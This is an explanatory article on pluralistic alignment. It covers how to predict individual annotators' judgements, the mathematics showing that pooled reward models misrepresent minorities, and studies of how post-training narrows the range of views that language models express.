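# Pluralistic alignment: predicting individual judgements instead of demographic averages

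## The task of predicting one person's judgement of a text

Pluralistic alignment is a branch of AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. It starts from the observation that people differ in their values and judgements, so a system that suits one person may not suit another. Most of the work concerns language models, and much of it reduces to predicting how a particular person will judge a given text.

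In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) asked people to imagine reading an email from a colleague and to rate its politeness from 1 ("not polite at all") to 5 ("very polite"). Each email received about seven ratings. In an invented example, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev rate one email 2, Eve and Farid rate it 4, and Grace rates it 5.

Datasets usually keep only the most common answer, called the majority label, which here is 2. This discards the ratings of three of the seven people. Storing the average is no better, since it is 3, a rating nobody gave. A label distribution (some papers say "soft label") records the share of people who gave each answer: 57% for 2, 29% for 4 and 14% for 5. It shows that people disagree about the email, but not who gave which rating. If a second email had the same distribution, Eve, Farid and Grace might again be the ones who found it polite,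 in which case they are probably lenient raters, or it might be three other people. Predicting Grace's next rating requires knowing which is true, and only separate records for each person and email show that.

People can disagree so widely about a text that there is no majority label to keep. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement. In one of its datasets, four people scored how closely "Have you seen an alien craft?" paraphrases "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5. They answered −3, −1, 4 and 5.

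Separate records also have a weakness, because a single rating is noisy. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the field, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite a finding that people contradict their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Grace's 5 partly reflects her own opinion, but it may also reflect something incidental, such as the time of day.

Grace and the others are annotators (some papers say "raters"), people whose judgements of texts are recorded in a dataset. Rating politeness is a subjective task, meaning that competent people can legitimately disagree about the correct label. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) describe this as "diverse valid beliefs" about what the label should be.

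Training a chatbot involves the same problem. Developers fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on examples of a particular task. One common method uses a reward model, which learns from human choices to score responses, and those scores then guide the language model's training. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a roadmap for pluralistic alignment, point out that such methods assume the model should fit the "average" human preference. The mathematics of this assumption is in the next section. Scoring a response means predicting how people would rate a text. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, therefore trained a model with a reward model's architecture to predict the ratings of individual annotators.

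### From noise to information

For a long time researchers saw disagreement between annotators as a defect in the data. Xu and Jurgens trace this approach to a statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method assumes that every item has one hidden true label, estimates how often each annotator errs, and uses those error rates and the annotators' labels to infer the true one. Under this assumption, Grace is a less accurate annotator than Ana. Crowdsourcing later made it cheap to collect several labels per text, and researchers mostly reduced them to one by majority vote and took high agreement as a sign of quality.

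Aroyo and Welty questioned in 2015 whether crowdsourced labels have a single truth behind them. In 2019 Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, a seemingly fairly objective task, and found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues named the alternative "data perspectivism" in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021). In its weak form, researchers gather many judgements of each item but may still reduce them to one label, while in its strong form they keep all the judgements through training and testing.

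Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) defend keeping divergent judgements in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*. They argue that the older view confuses two senses of "bias". An annotator far from the average is statistically biased but not necessarily prejudiced. She may belong to the community that a text is about and know more than the other annotators, in which case the average may reflect their prejudice. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all hold. She separates plausible variation from errors such as slips of attention.

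In practice, it is hard to separate dissenters from annotators who clicked at random. Keeping every annotator leaves the random clicks in the dataset, but removing unusual annotators also removes dissenters.

The amount of disagreement also depends on how annotators understand their task. Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and their agreement was 0.20 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The second group applied detailed written guidelines and scored 0.78. The third had only a short definition of hate speech and scored 0.15. A company that wants a model to enforce its content policy can therefore use detailed guidelines to remove most of the disagreement, and has good reason to. The case for perspectivism is strongest where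 the aim is to find out what people think.

Testing has lagged behind the theory. Plank observed in 2022 that most papers with new methods for learning from disagreement still tested them against a single label per item. Leonardelli and colleagues describe a competition that ran in 2021, 2023 and 2025, and only the 2025 edition asked entrants to predict each annotator's judgement.

### Three kinds of pluralism

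Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three things people might mean by a pluralistic model. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

- **Overton pluralism**: the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political scientist's term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Here the model would set out the cases for expanding broadly, for expanding with exemptions and for leaving things alone.
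- **Steerable pluralism**: the model faithfully follows a perspective that someone specifies. Told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it answers from that priority.
- **Distributional pluralism**: the model gives each answer as often as a particular population does. If residents split 50%, 30% and 20% over the three options, so do the model's answers.

None of these defines what it means to predict one person's judgement correctly, though steerable pluralism comes closest if the specified perspective is that of a single person. Sorensen and colleagues bring in individuals through a type of test, the "jury-pluralistic" benchmark. Each member *i* of a jury has a function *j<sub>i</sub>*(*x*, *y*) that scores response *y* to query *x*, and a welfare function combines the scores into one. Someone has to estimate each *j<sub>i</sub>* before the scores can be combined, which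 is the same prediction problem as in the email example.

Wu and Bodhwani treat individual prediction as related to pluralistic alignment but separate from it, because success with one user is no evidence about a population. Success with a population is also no evidence about one user, as one of their examples shows. Two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, but a model predicts 0.2 and 0.8. Its overall prediction of 50% for A is exactly right, although its predictions for both groups are badly wrong.

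Correct predictions for every member of a population can be added up to give the correct distribution of judgements, but you can't tell from the distribution alone which member holds which view. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) predicted each annotator's labels individually, then pooled the predictions into label distributions, and got competitive results in the 2025 competition.

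### What a model can know about a person

Studies differ mainly in what they tell the model about the annotator. There are five common options.

- **Nothing.** The model sees only the text and makes the same prediction for everybody. This is the baseline that any other information has to beat.
- **Demographic attributes**, recorded facts such as age, gender, race and education. A researcher can include them in fine-tuning, or can simply tell a model to answer as a person of that description, which is persona prompting.
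- **An annotator ID**, an arbitrary unique label such as "72". It carries no information until the model has trained on the judgements of annotator 72.
- **Past judgements.** These can go into the prompt as in-context examples, earlier ratings by the same person that the model reads before it predicts a new one.
- **A value profile**, a description of what the person cares about, in words or as scores from a questionnaire.

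Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offer a decomposition that helps to see what each option could contribute:

judgement = baseline for the text + shift for the person's demographic profile + residual

A model can infer the baseline from the text alone, and attributes can add any shift. The residual is whatever makes Grace differ from other people of her age, gender, race and education, and a model needs information about Grace herself to predict any of it. Much of the evidence in later sections bears on how large the residual is compared with the shift. For instance, Orlikowski and colleagues found that an ID helps far more than attributes when the model has trained on that person's judgements.

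### Two recurring datasets

Pei and Jurgens built the POPQUORN dataset with annotators who match the US population in sex, age and race. Two of its four parts come up often. For politeness, 506 annotators gave 25,042 ratings to 3,718 emails. Of these emails, 1,372 came from the archive of the energy company Enron, and the rest were rewrites by participants who had tried to make such emails more polite. For offensiveness, 262 annotators gave 13,036 ratings to 1,500 comments from the website Reddit. Both sets of ratings used a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha (interpreted much like kappa) of 0.43 for politeness and 0.29 for offensiveness, partly because the researchers deliberately favoured borderline comments.

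*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collects judgements of chatbot safety. Its conversations come from people who were trying to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to a series of questions about harm, bias, misinformation, political content and policy violations, and a single "yes" made that annotator's overall verdict "unsafe". Some conversations are mild, such as one reprinted in *SimBench* (2025) in which a person says they are fine and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to.

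DICES has two parts. DICES-990 holds 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 annotators in the United States and India. DICES-350 holds 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 Americans. The researchers removed 19 of these annotators for careless work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. A safety expert also labelled the 350 conversations, and the crowd's majority label contradicted the expert's in 34% of them. In nearly all of these disagreements, the expert saw a danger that the majority did not.

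Each POPQUORN annotator rated about 50 texts, while each DICES-350 annotator rated 350, so a model can learn much more about each person in DICES-350. But DICES-350 has only 104 annotators, far fewer than POPQUORN, so a full combination of age, gender, race and education can easily match just one person.

### People the model has seen, and new people

A test result means little without knowing which judgements the researchers kept out of training. The table shows four of the people from the opening example and four emails. A text split holds back the judgements marked T for testing, and an annotator split holds back those marked A. Under each split, the model trains on every judgement in the table that the split doesn't hold back.

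| | Email 1 | Email 2 | Email 3 | Email 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | | | | T |
| Ben | | | | T |
| Eve | | | | T |
| Grace | A | A | A | T, A |

With a text split, the model has already seen how Grace rated three emails and must predict her rating of a fourth. (Some papers, including one by Orlikowski and colleagues, call this the "instance split".) With an annotator split, the model has never seen Grace rate anything, and her ID doesn't help because it first appears in the test. But the model may have seen Ana, Ben and Eve rate the same emails, so it can predict Grace's ratings fairly well by learning how people in general rated each email, without learning anything about her. The useful measure is therefore the gain over a model that reads only the text.

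In-context examples make the distinction between known and new people somewhat less clear, because a model that never trained on Grace's ratings may still have ten of them in its prompt. When a study reports success with new people, it matters whether those people had to supply some judgements first.

Predicting a group's judgement is a different task. Researchers average the predictions for all members of a group, such as women over 60, and compare the result with the average of those members' actual ratings. Individual quirks partly cancel out in an average, so a method can do well on a group but poorly on each of its members. For this reason, Wang and colleagues, who use both POPQUORN and DICES, score individuals, groups and the whole population separately.

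### How researchers score predictions

Studies of this task often report F1 and macro-F1. F1 is calculated for a single label, and is high only if the model finds most of the cases with that label and is usually right when it predicts it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all labels, from 0 to 1, so rare labels count as much as common ones. In DICES-350, about 60% of the overall verdicts are "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A model that always predicts "safe" is right 60% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only about 0.25 because its F1 is zero for the other two labels.

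Error rate is the share of predictions that are wrong. In the 2025 competition, Leonardelli and colleagues calculated it for each text as the proportion of annotators whose label a system predicted incorrectly, then averaged the results over all texts.

Log loss applies to models that give probabilities. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's answer, averaged over all predictions, and again lower is better. If Grace answers 5, the loss is 0.22 if the model gave that answer a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if it gave it 0.1. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so when Grace's answer is hard to predict, a model does best by spreading probability across several answers.

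## Why a single averaged target misrepresents people who differ

Suppose ten people rate a joke from 1 ("not funny") to 5 ("very funny"), and five give it 1 while the other five give it 5. A model given only the joke has to make the same guess for all ten. A common way to score that guess is to square its distance from each rating and average the results. Guessing 1 is right for five people and off by 4 for the other five, so the average squared error is (0 + 16) / 2 = 8. Guessing 5 gives the same error. Guessing 3 is off by 2 for everyone, so the error is 4. This is the lowest error any single guess can get, even though nobody rated the joke 3.

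The same holds for any text. If its ratings *Y* have mean *μ* and the model guesses *c*, then

E[(*Y* − *c*)²] = (*μ* − *c*)² + Var(*Y*)

The first term is zero when the guess equals the mean. The second term doesn't contain *c*, so a model given only the text can't reduce it, however large the model or its training set. Part of this variance is noise in each person's ratings, and the rest is lasting differences between people (the demographic shift and the residual from the previous section). If each of the ten people would give the joke the same rating again tomorrow, the entire error of 4 comes from differences between them, and a model given the rater's identity could reduce the error to zero.

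Switching to log loss doesn't help the text-only model. Its best prediction is then a probability of one half each for ratings of 1 and 5, which gives a loss of 0.69. That prediction correctly shows that the joke is divisive, but not which of the two ratings any one person would give.

### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

Reward models usually learn from comparisons instead of ratings. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn these choices into scores, developers typically use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and it was still the usual choice in October 2026, according to Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. If responses A and B have rewards *r<sub>A</sub>* and *r<sub>B</sub>*, then

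P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r<sub>A</sub>* − *r<sub>B</sub>*)</sup>)

The chance of choosing A depends only on the gap between the rewards. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, and a gap of 2.2 in A's favour means 90%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With plenty of data on one pair, this brings the gap to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of recorded choices that went to A, so the predicted chance of choosing A matches that share.

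Suppose that 60% of people prefer A with probability 0.9, and the other 40% prefer B with probability 0.9. The pooled share for A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, so the fitted gap between A and B is ln(0.58 / 0.42), or about 0.32. The groups' own gaps are +2.2 and −2.2. A gap of 0.32 describes a person who slightly prefers A, but no one in this population has that preference. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this invented person a "mythical" user in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

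The pooled reward predicts individual judgements barely better than a coin flip here, with a log loss of 0.68 against 0.69. A model given each person's group has a log loss of 0.33.

The pooled gap differs from the average of the groups' gaps, which is 0.6 × 2.2 − 0.4 × 2.2 = 0.44. Pooling averages the probabilities of people's choices before converting them to rewards. The conversion formula is nonlinear, so averaging first gives a different answer from averaging afterwards. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a mixed population usually doesn't follow the Bradley-Terry formula, even if every person in it does.

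### How optimization turns a small lead into a near-monopoly

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust a language model so that its responses earn high rewards. If reward were all that counted, the model would always give the highest-scoring response, however small its lead. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 51% to 49% split in which the model produces only the majority's answer.

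In practice, developers also penalize the model for moving away from its original behaviour. They measure this change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and multiply it by a weight *β*. In the ideal result, the probability of each response is its original probability times e<sup>*r*/*β*</sup>, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the original model gave A and B equally often. With the pooled gap of 0.32, the trained model gives A 58% of the time if *β* is 1, 96% if *β* is 0.1, and 99.8% if *β* is 0.05. So with a light penalty, nearly everyone gets A, including the 40% of people who would choose B nine times out of ten. The reward model has the pooled share exactly right in all three cases, but optimization exaggerates it when the penalty is light.

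The penalty also carries over the original model's tilt, a side effect that Xiao and colleagues analyse. With the same reward model and *β* = 1, a model that started at giving A 90% of the time ends up at 93%, while one that started at 10% ends up at 13%. The next section covers measurements of how far real models narrow in training.

### More than two responses: the Borda count

Pooling favours the majority when there are two responses, but it can go against the majority when there are three or more. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average probability of beating another. Their proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a reward model that can give any response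 any score, apart from a small penalty on large scores. It doesn't assume that individuals follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

In a small example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three people rank blue first, red second and green third. If a colour gets one point each time a person prefers it to another colour, red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two, so including a colour that nobody ranks first changes the winner.

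Shirali and colleagues show how this can favor a mediocre response. In their example, one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium length. Averaged over users, the reward is 1.33 for long, 1.33 for short and 1 for medium. But medium wins 50.3% of its comparisons against either alternative, so it comes first in the Borda count. The ranking also depends on which responses the annotators compared. Using a survey of 5,101 Americans about buying an electric car, Shirali and colleagues found that a modest change in how often each answer appeared as the alternative in comparisons changed which answer came first, even with unlimited data.

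A comparison records which response someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from the information and 20% gain 20, the average benefit is 3.2 units per user, yet training on pooled comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the information out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only anonymous comparisons can always rank responses by average benefit.

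### What a distinct minority loses

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound on how much a group loses when a model is trained on everyone's pooled reward. This loss, called the alignment gap, is the difference between the scores of the group's ideal model and the pooled model, where each score is the group's own reward minus the KL penalty. The bound is above zero for any group whose preferences are distinctive enough, and it rises as those preferences move further from everyone else's and as the group's share of the data shrinks.

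The theorem assumes that each group follows the Bradley-Terry formula and that rewards are linear, meaning weighted sums of fixed, bounded features of the response. A group is "distinctive" if it differs from some second group more than any third group does. The minimum depends on constants that are hard to measure in a real system, so the theorem establishes that a loss exists but gives little information about its size.

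In their experiments, GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups, each instructed to have a different preference, and a single reward model was trained on the mixture. When the groups were equally large, the model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. At a ratio of 2 to 1, accuracy was 73% for the majority and 49% for the minority, and at 10 to 1 it was 72% and 42%. Most of the minority's drop in accuracy had therefore occurred by 2 to 1, when it still made up a third of the annotators. Simulated groups with contrasting instructions probably split more cleanly than real people do, so these figures are better treated as an illustration than as an estimate for any real population.

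### Theorems from 2025 and 2026

In later work, Gölz and colleagues examine whether pooled training at least does well by the average person. They measure this by "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the best average benefit any model could achieve to the average benefit the trained model achieves. They assume that each person's benefits lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with a parameter *s* for how reliably people pick what they like better.

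If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least roughly *s*/2. At *s* = 5 this minimum is 2.5, so in some populations any method would deliver only about 40% of the achievable benefit. RLHF can do much worse. With the KL penalty, its distortion can grow exponentially in *s*, and if the two responses in a comparison aren't sampled independently, it has no upper limit. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that looks for the model whose responses are hardest to beat in head-to-head votes, stays at about *s*/2. These figures are all worst cases, and distortion may be far lower in a typical population.

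Some patterns of preference can't be expressed by any single reward. For example, two thirds of choices might favour response A over B, two thirds B over C, and two thirds C over A, which is called a Condorcet cycle. To match these choices, each of the three reward gaps would have to be ln 2, or about 0.69, but the gaps around the cycle must add up to zero. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this example to explain why a richer reward model can't fix the problem. They split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from failing to tell responses apart, and it shrinks as the model uses more features. The other comes from cycles, and finer distinctions tend to expose more of them. In tests on ratings of jokes and sushi and on comparisons of chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate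 number of features.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that with at least three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. But they assume that each annotator's ranking is drawn at random and that every possible ranking has some chance of being drawn. Real annotators mostly agree that a fluent, relevant answer is better than gibberish, which should make cycles rarer. A single cycle among thousands of responses also needn't do much harm.

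Linear rewards can fail even when people agree. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with three responses at points 0, 1 and 2 on a line. If the line represents summary length, a linear reward must rank the shortest or longest first, even if everyone prefers the middle one. They also build on a 2024 proof by Ge and others that the usual fitting methods can violate a unanimous preference even when another linear reward would respect it. On a dataset of real people's choices, the method proposed by Nasipuri and colleagues reduced violations of unanimous and majority preferences by only 16%.

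### A correct total with both groups reversed

Pooling also weakens the tests that might reveal these problems. A population's share for A is the weighted sum of its groups' shares, so the total alone can't determine the shares of two groups. In the hypothetical example from Wu and Bodhwani, the model swaps two groups' probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 but still gets the total right. Its error, measured by total variation distance (the difference in probability when there are two options), is 0 for the population and 0.6 for each group.

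Such a model predicts individuals worse than one that ignores groups. Its log loss is 1.33, compared with 0.69 for a model that predicts 50% for everyone and 0.50 for one with the right group probabilities.

### When averaging is the right choice

Averaging works well when people broadly agree and their ratings differ mainly because of random noise. Suppose people's lasting opinions of a text have variance *τ*², and each rating adds noise with variance *s*² (not the *s* used for distortion). The mean rating of a large crowd estimates Grace's lasting opinion with an average squared error of *τ*², because the crowd's noise cancels out, while one earlier rating of the same text by Grace has an average squared error of *s*². So when *τ*² is smaller than *s*², the crowd's mean predicts Grace's opinion better than her own earlier rating does.

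A weighted average of her own rating and the crowd's mean is better still. The best one gives her rating a weight of *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²) and the crowd's mean the rest. For the joke, where all the variance is real disagreement, her rating gets all the weight. For a question such as whether a summary misstates a date, the crowd's mean should get nearly all of it. So a good predictor of individuals starts from the average and departs from it as far as the evidence about the person warrants.

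Pooled comparisons can also get the average right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Opinions on the Pell Grant violate this condition because they vary far more than opinions on, say, a paragraph about deadlines.

Some decisions also have to be the same for everyone. A hospital system can't rank the same patients for a kidney differently for each citizen with an opinion. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies kidney allocation, among other cases, using data on real people's preferences. Shirali and colleagues add that a shared standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual preference, and that a developer often can't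 tell what type of user is asking.

For such cases, they argue that the natural target is the average reward across users. Pooled training doesn't learn this average, as the gaps of 0.44 and 0.32 show. Learning it requires some information about who made which choice. Even a little helps, and they improve on standard training by pairing each comparison with another from the same person. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count tends to play down extreme preferences. This hurts the low-income students, but it also limits the influence of extremists, which is a reason not to give intense preferences their full weight.

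### What each remedy fixes

Researchers have proposed three main remedies: protecting the worst-off group, reproducing the distribution of views, and modelling individuals. For each remedy, the table shows the chance that a person prefers the response they receive to the other one. It uses the earlier example, in which 60% of people prefer A with probability 0.9 and 40% prefer B with probability 0.9.

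| What the model does | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A (pooled reward, light penalty) | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| Gives A half the time (best for the worst-off group) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gives A 58% of the time (matches the pooled choices) | 56% | 44% | 51% |
| Gives each person their group's favourite | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Protecting the worst-off group removes the inequality, but here it does so by making the majority worse off, which lowers the average. It works better when some response suits both groups. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a small model on film reviews, where a majority of users wanted positive text and a minority wanted short text. Training with a single reward produced positive but long-winded text, whereas their method produced text that was positive and short.

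The method first sorts annotators into groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, then retraining each reward model on the people assigned to it. After that, each update trains the language model to do better for whichever group is currently worst off. In the larger experiment with simulated annotators, GPT-4 judged answers by the minority's preferences and chose the resulting model's over the original model's 60% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained with a single reward model on a 10 to 1 mixture of majority and minority data. Results for the majority were no worse (57.5% against 55%), though the test had only 50 prompts.

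Shirali and colleagues object that "worst off" isn't well defined here. Only the differences between rewards can be inferred from people's choices, so adding 10 to all of one group's rewards fits its choices equally well but can change which group counts as worst off. The comparison data therefore can't determine how to compare benefits between groups, and anyone who uses this remedy has to decide that themselves.

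Training a model to reproduce the distribution of preferences stops a small majority from determining every response. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the trained model gives each response as often as the reward model implies. They report a 29% to 41% closer match on two language models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead trains a set of reward models in which the share that favours a response equals the share of annotators who favour it. This method needs no names or group labels, and each reward model represents a coherent point of view.

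Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model output a range of scores for each response, where a wide range indicates likely disagreement. They tested this on data that mixed two labelling instructions, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Scoring each response by the bottom of its range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The method improves safety in practice, but it doesn't help predict individual judgements. For the joke at the start of this section, even a perfect distribution of scores leaves the squared error at 4.

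Only modelling individuals, or at least the right groups, can reduce that error. It is also the only remedy in the table that raises the minority's figure without lowering the majority's. The obstacles are data and computation. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) calls separate rewards for millions of people "computationally prohibitive" and studies how to choose a small set of rankings that represents everyone fairly. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) uses anonymous feedback to learn a few directions along which preferences vary, then adapts the model to individual users. A new user still has to provide some information before the model can place them along those directions.

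When one decision affects many people, having information about each of them gives a developer more options, though it doesn't determine which one to choose. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximize total benefit while limiting the harm to any person or group, assuming that each person's benefit is linear in known features. Protecting the worst-off person is a special case of this approach. A developer with only anonymous pooled comparisons can't enforce such a limit, because they can't tell from the data who is being harmed.

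## What preference training does to the range of views a model expresses

If the mathematics of the previous section applies to real models, a model that slightly favours some answers before training should give almost only those answers afterwards. Researchers test this by comparing a base model, which has only learned to predict the next word of existing text, with an assistant built from it. The steps in between, called post-training, usually begin with instruction tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, and continue with preference training such as RLHF. Most comparisons measure the combined effect of both.

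### Models before and after alignment

Sorensen and colleagues ran one of the early comparisons for their 2024 roadmap. They asked five base models, and six assistants built from them, multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and a 120-item personality test. They then compared the probability each model gave to an answer with the share of people who chose it, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they diverge.

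After alignment, the distance between the models' survey answers and Americans' rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the larger of two LLaMA2 models from Meta. The distance between Japanese and American answers was 0.26, so both models were further from Americans than the Japanese were, even before alignment. Alignment increased the distance in 23 of 24 comparisons, and the aligned models concentrated their probability on fewer answers. The exception was GPT-3 on the personality test, but the researchers couldn't confirm that the two versions OpenAI then offered were a base model and its assistant. They tested only three model families and called the evidence initial.

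Newer models show the same pattern. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three pairs of base and assistant models answer 59 survey questions about economics in their own words, as if they were participants, and used another model to sort the replies into the survey's four options. The average total variation distance from real Americans' answers was 0.25 to 0.27 for the base models and 0.37 to 0.46 for the assistants. An even split over the four options would have scored 0.27, so the base models did hardly better than that and the assistants did worse. The assistants also repeated the same phrases far more often, even when the researchers made the models' word choice more random.

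It is less clear how much of this comes from preference training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of four small models throughout post-training and had them answer 550 questions on contested topics. Instruction tuning on real chatbot conversations raised one model's probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points within the first tenth of training. The same model instead became more supportive of immigration when tuned on a different instruction dataset.

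Preference training afterwards usually changed less. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, no stance on abortion, immigration or climate change moved by more than 13 points. Another method raised support on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small shifts to the data, because the preferred and rejected responses in a standard preference dataset express nearly the same values. When they built pairs that differed in values, preference training did reshape the model's stances. Their results suggest that pooling preferences only partly explains why assistants express a narrower range of views, although they measured average stances and not the spread of answers.

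### Training on different groups' feedback

If preference data can change a model's values, it should matter whose preferences are used. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* with 1,095 participants from the United States and Germany. Each participant read five responses to prompts about gender and rated each response from 1 to 5 for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The responses came from a model without safety filtering, which was sometimes given instructions such as to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy.

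Participants gave differing ratings to about 85% of the responses they rated in common. Some of this disagreement was between demographic groups. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings and are not differences in points on the scale. People within the same group also disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when all raters agree, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity within every group that the researchers used for training.

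They then fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on different versions of the ratings. GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time, scored the results. A difference of 0.05 in the table means five percentage points. Each of the last five rows shows one option's effect minus the other's.

| Comparison | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's feedback instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
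| Liberals' feedback instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants' feedback instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Five-point scale instead of two-point | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| All ratings instead of the majority label | Toxicity | −0.084 |
| All ratings instead of unanimous ones only | Toxicity | −0.203 |
| DPO instead of GRPO | Toxicity | −0.139 |
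| DPO instead of GRPO | Emotional awareness | +0.055 |

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The comparison with DPO used models trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together. Training with DPO on toxicity alone reduced toxicity even more, by 0.243 compared with 0.159 for joint DPO training.

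The group effects are statistically clear but small. Switching from men's to women's feedback changed toxicity about as much as switching from a two-point to a five-point scale, and less than the other technical choices did.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, because training on all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than training on majority labels. But averaging the ratings of each response, which also leaves a single label, lowered toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as the 0.242 from keeping every rating. So most of the benefit over majority labels doesn't require keeping the dissenters' ratings separate. A simpler explanation is that an average still reflects how strongly people objected. Using only unanimous ratings did poorly, which is unsurprising because it discards most of the data.

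The experiment shows that feedback from different groups produces different models. It doesn't establish whether women prefer the model trained on women's feedback, because one automatic judge scored every model by the same standard. Participants came from only two countries and all the prompts were about gender, so the effects may differ elsewhere.

### Twenty-one models and 15,000 people

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked at finished assistants from many developers. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and picked one of four responses, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. For a prompt such as "I'm struggling with a loss", one response might appeal to the user's faith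 while another offers secular comfort.

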